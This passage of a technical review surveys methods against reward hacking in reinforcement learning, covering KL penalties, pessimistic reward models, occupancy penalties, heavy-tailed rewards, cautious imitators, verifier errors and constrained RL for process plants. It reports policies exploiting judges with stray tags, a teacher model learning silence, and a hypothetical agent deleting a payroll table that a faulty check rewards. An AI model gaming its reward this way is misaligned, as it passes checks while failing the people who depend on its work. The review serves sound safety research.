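With the rule, the penalty did not help, and it lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points. This supports the recipes that drop it, at least for problems with a single checkable answer. With the judge, the larger model trained without a penalty lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems, while the effect on the smaller model was modest. Ackermann and colleagues saw unpenalised models produce unnecessary brackets and new HTML tags that fooled the judge. They repeated only the smaller model's runs, so the estimate of the larger model's loss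 comes from a single run.

Stopping early might have saved some of that accuracy, which peaked early in the unpenalised runs they plotted. But another of their experiments suggests the penalty can do more than early stopping. They trained models to follow general instructions, using a reward model, and stopped every run early according to its win rate during training. A 3-billion-parameter model then beat the reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with one. This differs from what Gao and colleagues found in 2022, perhaps because of the training settings Gao and colleagues warned about.

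### A reward model that errs on the low side

If the danger lies in answers that the reward model overrates, developers could correct the reward model instead of restricting the policy. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They first trained an ordinary reward model on human preferences, then trained it further. In each step of this second round, a language model wrote 64 answers to a prompt, and the answer that the reward model scored highest was selected. Training then lowered that answer's score relative to an answer from the reference policy. A second term in the objective kept the reward model's predictions consistent with the recorded preferences, so that it could not just lower every score.

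The result was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, using a policy with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged how often each policy's summary beat one written by a person.

| Reward model | Penalty | Win rate | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

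Removing the penalty ruined the summaries with the ordinary reward model but improved them with the pessimistic one. In the pessimistic case, the policy's divergence from the reference was 114 nats, which means that its summaries were typically about 10⁴⁹ times as likely under the policy as under the reference. If distance from the reference were enough to do the damage, that policy should have been poor.

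The pessimistic method beat ordinary penalised training by only 0.6 points on this task, but by 6.5 points (98.3 against 91.8) on a second task, writing positive film reviews. The two unpenalised summarising policies ended at different distances, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the reward model.

Pessimistic training can correct only the reward model's errors that come up during that training. If an overrated action appears once in 10,000 answers, a batch of 64 will contain it about 0.6% of the time. The reward model could therefore keep overrating the records agent's deletion of the payroll table, and a policy trained without a penalty could then learn to delete it often. The guarantee that Xu and colleagues prove for their method covers only policies that best-of-n sampling can produce and whose answers are well represented in the preference data.

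### Moving the reference

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets. Like GARDO, this method periodically replaces the frozen copy with the current policy. In theory a reset only weakens the penalty. Each round multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), so after k rounds the best policy is

q(a) · exp(k · r(a)/β) / Z

which is also the best policy under a single penalty with weight β/k. Five rounds at a weight of 0.3 should therefore end in the same place as one long run at 0.06.

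Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings on the Reddit summaries, using a separate gold reward model to provide the true score. The policy had 1 billion parameters, and the resets came every 200 updates. After 1,200 updates, the two policies had similar scores from the reward model they trained on, as the theory predicts, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets. None of the fixed weights they tried matched the resets in plots of gold score against distance from the initial model. Lowering the weight step by step, on the schedule that is equivalent in theory, helped but did not match the resets either.

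In the main comparison, resets raised this model's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. They also raised the win rates of two of the other three models, by 8 and 16 points, but made almost no difference to the third, which already won 82.5% of the time.

So the two methods differed in true quality, even though in theory they should reach the same result and the reward model scored them similarly. Like the experiment with the pessimistic reward model, this suggests that distance matters mostly because it indicates how far the reward can be trusted. But both experiments measured the average quality of summaries, and neither tested for rare, disastrous outputs.

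Ackermann and colleagues attribute the resets' advantage to the shape of the reward. Some policies are at a sharp peak, where a slight change to the network's parameters greatly lowers the reward. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar answers, a sharp peak is probably an error in the reward model. Training for longer between resets lets the policy reach flatter regions. In their runs, the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the parameters, shrank late in each round, as did the reward model's errors.

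Gradient regularisation aims for flat regions directly. It replaces the KL penalty with one on the squared size of the gradient and needs no frozen copy of the model. The program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes it again, and uses the difference to steer away from steep regions. With the language-model judge, the larger model reached 67.8% on the mathematics problems, compared with 55.5% under the KL penalty. With the rule, it reached 75.7%, better than with no penalty.

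The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, such as valve settings, and extends to language only by analogy. Ackermann and colleagues also caution that the method could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong, although they did not see this happen. The records agent's faulty check could create such a region, because every command that empties the table passes, however the agent words it.

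## Where staying close to the reference fails

The language-model experiments measured how far a model's word choices had moved from the reference. In a plant, the state that the actions produce matters more, and a series of slightly unusual actions can produce a very unusual state.

Suppose the pressure vessel loses 1% of any excess pressure each minute, and each extra percentage point of heater power adds 0.01 bar. Operators vary the heater around its usual setting with a standard deviation of 2 points, independently from minute to minute, so the pressure varies around 8 bar with a standard deviation of 0.14 bar. A learned controller keeps the same spread in heater power but averages half a point more. Its divergence from the operators is 0.03 nats per decision, but the pressure now settles around 8.5 bar and exceeds that level half the time, up from 0.02% under the operators. The divergence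 between the two pressure distributions is 6.2 nats, about 200 times the divergence of a single action.

The action divergence adds up to a large total over a day, 45 nats, but the total would be the same for a controller that adds half a point one minute and removes it the next, which hardly changes the pressure. A penalty weight high enough to stop the drift would also suppress this harmless variation.

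### Penalising where the policy ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising changes in the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each state-action pair. They start by defining a reasonable proxy reward as one that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, because designers choose proxies that seem to track what they want in the situations they have in mind. Reward hacking occurs when training on such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference.

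One of their examples is a simulated motorway where a few self-driving cars influence the traffic around them. The true reward is shorter commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. A policy trained on average speed blocks the on-ramp with stopped cars, which keeps traffic on the motorway moving freely but leaves the drivers on the ramp stuck indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the reference's records don't show the correlation failing.

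The definition sets a low bar if the reference is poor, since a policy only has to beat it. But it does lead to a guarantee. Measure each policy's gain over the reference in standard deviations of the reward under the reference. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ (new share)² / (reference share) − 1

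Suppose the operators kept the vessel in hot states 1% of the time, a new policy does so 10% of the time, and nothing else changes. The chi-squared divergence is 0.82. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy gain has to exceed 0.54 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. If the policy spends half its time in hot states, the divergence rises to 24 and the required proxy gain to 3 standard deviations. The KL divergence rises much less, from 0.14 to 1.6 nats, because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the shares, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself.

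The bound holds only if the new policy stays within states and actions that the reference has visited at least occasionally. If it leaves them, the divergence is infinite and the correlation guarantees nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide a comparable guarantee.

Nobody can list the occupancy measure of a realistic system, so the training program trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell the new policy's states and actions from the reference's. The discriminator's output approximates the log-ratio of the two occupancy measures, and the program uses it to compute the penalty.

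Their clearest test uses a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the policy decides how much insulin to give. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands, with the best penalty weight for each method.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Reference | −72.6 |
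| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse, but the resulting policy was no better than the reference, and its score varied a lot between runs. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, stay close to the reference in its actions, and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The chi-squared occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward, and the KL occupancy penalty closed 81%. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing states instead of only actions, and the choice of divergence mattered less.

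The occupancy penalty's advantage was not uniform. In the traffic simulator, the KL penalty on actions improved substantially on the reference, and a version of the occupancy penalty based only on states did worse than the action penalty. For a language model that writes a single reply, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent. The two differ for agents that use tools, because an agent's actions can change what it observes later. After the records agent deletes a table, for example, every later query returns something different.

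Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found two practical weaknesses in this method. The original program gave the discriminator too few updates, so the discriminator underestimated how unusual some states were, and the policy still entered states that the reference had never visited. Training the discriminator longer reduced those visits. The experimenters had also picked the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

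Their own method considers every true reward that would have the assumed correlation with the proxy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the policy maximises

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

This is the exact worst case, so it is never lower than the earlier bound. In the example where states are hot 10% of the time, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of 0.39 standard deviations instead of 0.32. In experiments, the resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than the original method and competitive true rewards. But Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and chose the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. In the glucose simulator, their discriminator detected no unvisited states,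 and they suspect it may have missed some.

### When no penalty weight works

An occupancy penalty can separate a harmful policy from a good one only if the harmful policy is further from the reference, relative to the reward it earns. For example, suppose the reference earns a reward of 10, a good policy earns 14 at a distance of 2, and a policy that exploits the proxy earns 30 at a distance of 5. The good policy beats the reference only if the penalty weight is below 4/2, or 2. It beats the exploiting policy only if the weight is above 16/3, or about 5.3, so no weight does both. If the exploiting policy were at a distance of 12, any weight between 1.6 and 2 would work.

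Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, made this calculation for four small grid-based games. Ten times for each game, they trained a safe reference policy, an exploiting policy and a policy on the true reward, then looked for a penalty weight at which the true-reward policy would rank highest. In one game, where the agent can flip a switch that makes worthless rocks score ten points, no weight worked in any run. In another, a weight worked in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the divergence and on how they converted the learned values into a policy. In the other two, the share ranged from 0% to 60%. The calculation compares only three policies and does not train with the penalty, so some intermediate policy might still have improved on the reference.

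Their alternative is to filter the experience the policy learns from. When a reward differs noticeably from what the program's reward model predicted, the program trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both using its current reward estimates and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. In the four games and three simulated robot tasks, this method did about as well as training on the true reward. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

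The filter estimates rewards from a starting set of data, which must contain no exploits. If those estimates favour an exploit, the filter lets it through. In a game about watering tomatoes, where stepping into a bucket makes every plant look watered, the method worked only when Opryshko and colleagues gave it a model of the world that tracked the plants' real state.

### Rare and enormous rewards

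KL divergence increases only slightly when a policy makes rare events more likely, which becomes a serious problem when a few of those events carry enormous rewards. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference.

The theorem applies when the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, meaning the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For example, suppose that probability is 1/t² for every t above 1, so the average reward is 2. A new policy raises the probability of exceeding some large t to 10/t and otherwise copies the reference. Each of those rewards is at least t, so they add at least about 10 to the average.

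| t | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

The gain is about the same in every row, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. Tightening the limit on divergence therefore doesn't help, because the policy can get the same gain from a rarer, larger reward. When the reward has a heavy tail, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also fails, because its normalising constant Z is infinite at every penalty weight β. Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference.

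With a light tail, such as one where the probability of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same change would instead require 9.7 nats of divergence at t = 100 and almost exactly 10 nats at t = 10,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, a limit on divergence always limits the average reward, and that the possible gain approaches zero as the limit does.

A measured reward is the true quality plus some error, and the theorem still applies when only the error has a heavy tail. A policy can then get an enormous measured reward while its true quality stays at the reference's level. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, true quality instead rises without limit as the penalty weight falls. The researchers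 doubt that quality and error are independent in practice. The curves in which a gold reward model's score rises and then falls also suggest that they are not.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with an ordinary penalty, the reward and the divergence would grow together.

They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They then scored 16,000 passages written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling only. The small model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama passages both looked close to a bell curve, which has a light tail. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Since a chatbot is a more realistic reference than random tokens, they concluded that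 Starling probably has a light tail. Samples of this size provide little evidence about events rarer than one in tens of thousands, so they also searched directly for high-scoring strings, and the rewards they found were small.

So the reward models in use then probably did not have this problem, but a plant's instruments easily could. A faulty flow meter might report a hundred times the true flow, and a controller that learned to trigger the fault would need to do so only rarely to earn a high reward.

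The remedy is to cap the reward. If the vessel can't produce more than 5 tonnes an hour, the reward shouldn't keep rising for readings above 5. When every reward lies between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.0105 nats can raise the average reward by at most 0.07. The cap has to apply to each reward separately. If designers cap only the average, the policy can still reach the cap through one rare, enormous reward, with almost no divergence.

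Replacing KL with chi-squared also helps. For the change in the table's middle row, the chi-squared divergence is about 100. The gain in average reward is at most √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference, so the chi-squared penalty works whenever that standard deviation is finite. The standard deviation is finite for a tail of 1/t³ but infinite for 1/t².

Neither remedy changes anything for the records agent. Its reward never exceeds 1, and emptying the table still earns it.

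### An imitation of the trusted operators

The reference policy is usually only an imitation of people the designers trust, so a learned policy can stay close to it and still behave completely differently from those people.

Suppose the company's staff never delete the payroll table, and a model trained on their work gives deletion a probability of 1 in 10,000. The staff's divergence from the model is only 0.0001 nats, so by the usual measure the imitation is excellent. A new policy that matches the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the staff. If the new policy is allowed to diverge from the model by 1 nat, it could delete the table about 15% of the time. Training an imitator reduces the trusted person's divergence from the imitator, but a small divergence in that direction implies very little about actions the person never takes.

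Cohen and colleagues argue that the gap is worst in unprecedented situations. A careful imitator that has never seen how people respond to some event has to give some probability to many different responses, because it can't rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then find the one with the highest reward and make it the usual response.

The proof uses an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the records so far, there is another that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then pursues the reward as effectively as it can. Both fit the records equally well because the event has not happened yet. The second program gets less weight only because of the extra length needed to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy.

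If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator gives the reward-seeking programs at least about a millionth of its total weight. A policy that switches to their behaviour therefore diverges from the imitator by at most 13.9 nats in total, however long the behaviour lasts. A real description would take more than 20 bits, but the limit on divergence doesn't depend on how safe the original people were.

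More data helps surprisingly little. As the dataset grows, simple events are less likely to be new, so the simplest new event still to come takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers still encounter unfamiliar road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

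No real network is this ideal imitator, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in the teacher experiment, where the policy learned to send empty replies. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and served as the reference policy. Empty replies raised the reward because the student often sent an empty message back, and the program that scored the student's mood rated an empty message 0.5 out of 1, higher than an unhappy one.

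With a budget of 20 nats for the conversation, the teacher could switch almost entirely to silence. It also changed from double to single line spacing, which left room for more exchanges and so more reward. With 10 nats, it switched to silence only partly. Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations. It rated the untrained model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time, and better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

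If a behaviour adds 10 nats of divergence, the reference would produce it about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student apologising for being a bother. If they are right, the policy diverged more from real teachers than from Mixtral. Nobody measured the divergence from real teachers, so this conclusion is a judgement. The experiment also doesn't test the theory's claim that the most rewarding policies tend to be simple, since silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded. But it does show that a divergence limit that designers might consider fairly tight can allow a permanent change in behaviour.

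### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator as the reference, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible description of the trusted person gives it, rather than an average over all the descriptions. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

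Suppose the records agent gets an unfamiliar request and has two plausible models of what the staff would do. The first gives 90% to running a query and 10% to deleting a table. The second gives 70% to the query, 30% to emailing a colleague and nothing to deletion. The cautious imitator runs the query 70% of the time, never deletes the table or emails a colleague, and asks for help the other 30% of the time. An ordinary imitator that weighted both models equally would give deletion 5%, and training could then raise that probability.

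If the true description of the staff is among those the imitator considers, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the staff would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the staff. If the staff would never delete the table, the policy can't either. The imitator keeps every description whose weight is high enough relative to the better-supported ones, and the designer can set that threshold low enough to make dropping the true one as unlikely as they like. A lower threshold also leads to more disagreement among the descriptions and more requests for help.

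Those requests become rarer with experience, but the decline can be slow. The theory guarantees that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. A probability that falls as t to the power −0.34, where t is the number of decisions, meets this condition and is still about 1% after a million decisions. A controller that acts once a minute would then make about 14 requests a day after nearly two years. It would also need something safe to do while it waited for an answer.

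The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build the imitator. It has to track how well each of an enormous range of possible descriptions fits the records, and no one has found a practical approximation. One obvious approach is to train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues think this may be progress, but are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every important possibility. Networks trained on the same records could easily make the same mistake.

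### A reference that is wrong

Even a perfect copy of the trusted policy is only as good as that policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* works out what a KL penalty can guarantee when the program that checks a model's answers accepts some wrong ones. Let p₀ be the share of answers that pass the check at the start of training, and let the reward be 1 for passing and 0 otherwise. If training starts from the reference and follows the exact gradient, then at every later point

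KL ≤ (1 − p₀) / β

By Pinsker's inequality, the share of answers that are wrong but pass can then differ from the reference's share by at most √(KL/2).

At the penalty weights that developers normally use, this limit allows almost any change in behavior. If 60% of answers pass at the start and β is 0.05, the limit is 8 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then rules out nothing. A β of 10 would limit the change in any outcome's probability to 14 percentage points. But the best policy under that penalty would raise the pass rate only from 60% to 62%, so there would be little point in training.

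The more basic problem is that the limit restricts decreases in the share of wrong answers as much as increases. If 30% of the reference's answers are wrong but pass, a policy that stays very close to it will give such answers about 30% of the time.

No adjustment to the penalty can correct for a checker that accepts wrong answers. Suppose the checker accepts two answers, A and B, and only one is right. The scores, probabilities and updates during training are the same whichever one is right. An update that makes B rarer removes errors if A is right, but removes correct answers if B is right. The KL divergence depends only on the probabilities under the policy and the reference, so it is also the same in both cases. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no method using only the training record can guarantee fewer errors without also risking correct answers. If the policy has learned to favour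 the right answer more strongly than the reference does, the penalty can even undo that progress by making the wrong answer more common again.

The proposed remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers, which supplies the missing information about which ones are right. In the paper's language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to convert six digits into twelve using a table of rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were correct and whose earlier digits were not. Before reinforcement learning, 30.5% of answers were correct, and another 39.1% were wrong but passed. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, 99.4% passed but only 2.2% were correct.

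When answers were audited, the training program also estimated which changes to the model would make the audited errors less likely, and added those changes to each update. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%. Auditing a quarter of them, about 72 answers per run, raised it to 95.2%. None of these runs had a KL penalty, so they don't test the penalty.

The errors were also very common from the start, so even a small sample contained many. If the records agent deleted the payroll table once in 10,000 accepted commands, the roughly 290 audits in a fully audited run would have about a 3% chance of including even one case. Auditors would have to look specifically for dangerous commands, which requires some idea of which commands are dangerous.

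A weak reference can be a problem even when the checker works correctly. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), the references for the glucose and traffic simulators were trained to imitate a few demonstrations. A policy trained with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' divergence penalties did worse than one trained on a repaired reward. The repair uses the reference only for comparison. The program trains a policy on the faulty reward, collects preferences between that policy's runs and the reference's, and uses them to learn a correction to the reward. The correction mostly preserves the original reward where it already ranked a pair of runs correctly, and mainly lowers the reward of the worse run where the ranking was wrong.

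The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference in all four test environments. The method still matched or beat its competitors when the reference was a network with random settings, which would be useless to stay close to. But the answers came from a simulation based on the true reward, not from people. In the glucose simulator, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. The method also has to run the exploiting policy to show what it does, so a plant would need a simulator good enough to reproduce the exploit.

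### A plant state that the reference has never seen

Now suppose the vessel's cooling line becomes partly blocked, a fault that doesn't appear in the plant's records. The pressure is normal but rising, and the right response is to cut the heat completely. In ordinary operation at this pressure, operators cut the heat once in 10,000 decisions. A reference policy trained on their records doesn't account for the blockage, so it gives cutting the heat the same low probability.

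A policy that always cuts the heat here would have a divergence of 9.2 nats, the same as for full power earlier. Cutting the heat would need a reward 9.2β higher than carrying on just to become equally likely. The penalty discourages the safe action as strongly as the dangerous one because they are equally rare in the records.

If the blockage produces a combination of temperature and pressure unlike anything in the records, the reference may instead spread its probability widely, as Cohen and colleagues' careful imitator would. Then almost any action, including full heat, incurs only a small penalty. The designer can't easily predict which of these will happen, because a network's output far from its training data depends on details of the training.

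An occupancy penalty discourages the policy from entering unfamiliar states during training, but a blocked pipe can put the plant into one whatever the policy does. A measure of unfamiliarity, such as HOFLON's reconstruction error, could warn the operators that the plant is in a state unlike those in the controller's training data. They could not use it to decide whether to cut the heat, open the vent or leave everything alone, because that decision requires someone to have already worked out what the vessel can withstand.

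## Constrained reinforcement learning: limits on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning builds that kind of knowledge into training by defining a cost signal, such as minutes spent above 9 bar, and limiting its average.

The mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem: the states, the actions, the rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The constrained version adds one or more cost signals, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is to maximise

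J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c is its expected total cost, and d is the limit.

The usual solution is the Lagrangian method. The program trains the policy to maximise

J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes:

new λ = old λ + η · (J_c − d)

where η is a small step size and λ never falls below zero.

Like β, the multiplier is a penalty weight, but the program sets it automatically and it penalises a specified harm. The cost of an action does not depend on how often the operators took it. When the cooling line is blocked, cutting the heat incurs no cost, while full heat incurs one if it pushes the pressure over 9 bar.

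### Running hot on a third of days

Suppose the vessel can run in only two ways, normal or hot. On a normal day, the pressure stays below 9 bar. On a hot day, the controller earns 6 more units of reward, but the pressure is above 9 bar for 3 minutes. The limit is an average of 1 minute a day above 9 bar.

With multiplier λ, a hot day is worth 6 − 3λ more than a normal one. If λ is below 2, the best policy runs hot every day, which breaks the limit and pushes λ up. If λ is above 2, it never runs hot, and λ falls. λ settles at 2, where both kinds of day are equally good and the policy can mix them. Running hot on a fraction p of days has an average cost of 3p minutes, so the best mixture that meets the limit has p = 1/3.

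This policy satisfies its constraint exactly, yet the pressure exceeds 9 bar on about 122 days a year. The cost signal counts only minutes above 9 bar, so three minutes at 9.9 bar count the same as three minutes at 9.1 bar.

A higher reward for hot days doesn't make them more frequent. If the product's price rises and a hot day earns 9 extra units, the multiplier rises to 3 and the policy still runs hot a third of the time. A fixed penalty of 2.5 per minute would have prevented every hot day at the old price but none at the new one. The designer can also read from the multiplier how much reward a looser limit would add. At a multiplier of 2, allowing one more minute a day would earn 2 more units.

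The limit doesn't hold while the multiplier λ is still adjusting. If λ starts at zero and η is 0.1, the policy runs hot in each of the first ten rounds of training, and λ rises by 0.2 each time. After that, training repeats a cycle in which one hot round raises λ by 0.2 and two normal rounds bring it back down. The average cost over these later rounds meets the limit, but if training stops after a hot round, the saved policy runs hot every day. A real network changes more gradually and can learn to mix hot and normal running, though its costs often oscillate in a similar way.

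### Averages, probabilities and every step

Bloor and colleagues distinguish between safety limits that must hold on average and those that must hold at every time step, and between limits that apply during training and those that apply only afterwards. They write that process plants typically need limits to hold at every step in both phases, while standard constrained methods mainly keep the finished policy within them on average.

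A chance constraint caps the probability of a violation, so it falls between an average limit and an every-step limit. For example, it could allow the policy to let the vessel's pressure exceed 9 bar on at most 1% of days, whereas an every-step limit would never allow it.

An average limit does imply a weak chance constraint. By Markov's inequality, if the vessel averages 1 minute a day above 9 bar, it can spend 30 minutes or more there on at most one day in 30. A designer could lower the average limit to 0.01 minutes a day to guarantee that at most 1% of days include a minute or more above 9 bar. But the policy could then run hot only one day in 300, a third as often as the 1% rule allows.

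Process engineers have developed more direct methods. Bloor and colleagues describe Petsagkourakis and others' chance-constrained policy optimisation, which trains the policy against tighter limits than the real ones. If the vessel's limit is 9 bar, for example, the policy might train against 8.7, with the program adjusting that margin until enough simulated batches stay below 9.

Another option is to set the average limit to zero. Time above 9 bar can't be negative, so an average of zero rules out any violation, apart from events with zero probability. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue for this whenever a violation would be catastrophic, because no average number of violations above zero is then acceptable. They assume training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm.

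When the cost limit is zero, the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall, because cost can't be negative. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a simulated house in Brussels, where the controller had to minimise a heat pump's energy use while keeping the temperature within comfort bounds. Some episodes started outside the bounds, so no policy could achieve zero cost. The researchers trained two Lagrangian algorithms five times each, and the multiplier reached its maximum of 100 in all ten runs.

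The table gives averages over three two-week winter-season tests. A kelvin-hour is one hour spent one degree outside the bounds.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| SAC, fixed weight of 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, fixed weight of 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, fixed weight of 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, fixed weight of 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
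| DDPG with a multiplier | 2.76 | 12.7 |

With both SAC and DDPG, two common learning algorithms, the supposedly hard limit was still violated in every case. It behaved like a large fixed penalty, whose size the designers had set when they chose the maximum.

### Keeping to the limit while learning

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every update within the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a simplified version. The program chooses the change Δ in the network's parameters that maximises g · Δ, where g is the estimated gradient of the reward, subject to

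J_c(old policy) + b · Δ ≤ d

where b is the gradient of the cost. A second condition limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The program then tests the update and shrinks it if the reward or cost does not behave as predicted. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the guarantee as near-satisfaction: an update can overshoot the limit, but only by a bounded error.

CPO can become too cautious when the cost limit is zero. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it takes whatever step reduces cost fastest. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which the reward lies beyond a state where one action is dangerous and another is safe. The fastest way to reduce cost is to avoid that state, so CPO never learns to go there and choose the safe action. Their method requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, so the policy can still learn the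 safe action. They prove that an idealised version reaches zero cost, and the highest reward possible at zero cost, in any finite problem where zero cost is achievable.

In 2019 Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards and separate cost signals. It gave researchers a common test, and its successor, Safety Gymnasium, is still widely used. In 2020 Stooke and colleagues proposed PID Lagrangian methods to reduce the multiplier's oscillation. The ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, which makes it an integral controller, a type that tends to overshoot. PID methods also respond to the current violation and to how fast it is changing.

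*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares both with a multiplier based on active disturbance rejection control, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The table gives violation rates during training with PPO.

| Simulated task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
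| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |

The rates varied by 13 to 25 percentage points within each method, so PID's effect is hard to distinguish from chance. Even the best method broke the limit about half the time on two of the tasks, which would be unacceptable when training on a real vessel. More recent methods do better on some robot tasks. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violation rates below 0.5% on two of them, with rewards close to the best competitor's.

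### Results on process tasks

Industrial problems have proved harder. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi et al., 2025) tested eight constrained algorithms on eight planning and control problems, including fuel blending, chemical production scheduling, compressor maintenance and power-grid operation. An algorithm met the constraint if its average cost in evaluation was at most 25.

The most successful algorithm, a Lagrangian version of trust region policy optimisation, did so on five problems. CPO managed four, and the PID method only one. The researchers also counted a problem as solved if some algorithm met the budget and came within 35% of the best possible reward, which they calculated with a conventional optimisation program. None of the algorithms solved the blending problem or either of the two scheduling problems, all of which the conventional program solved while enforcing every constraint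 exactly.

Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the structure of these problems. In scheduling, a slight change to a batch size can leave equipment unavailable for the next task, so a small change in the policy can cause a large jump in cost. The consequences also appear several steps later, which makes the multiplier's signal noisy. A pressure vessel with smooth dynamics should be easier, but a plant that also schedules batches would present the same difficulty.

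If training can't guarantee that a policy is safe, engineers can test it before they deploy it. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a finished policy under sensor noise, delays and drift, focusing on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe operation. It estimates the policy's risk of failure from the results, then adds a margin based on 500 other policies with measured failure rates. It approves the policy only if the total is at most 5%. In uncertain cases, a conventional controller stays in control.

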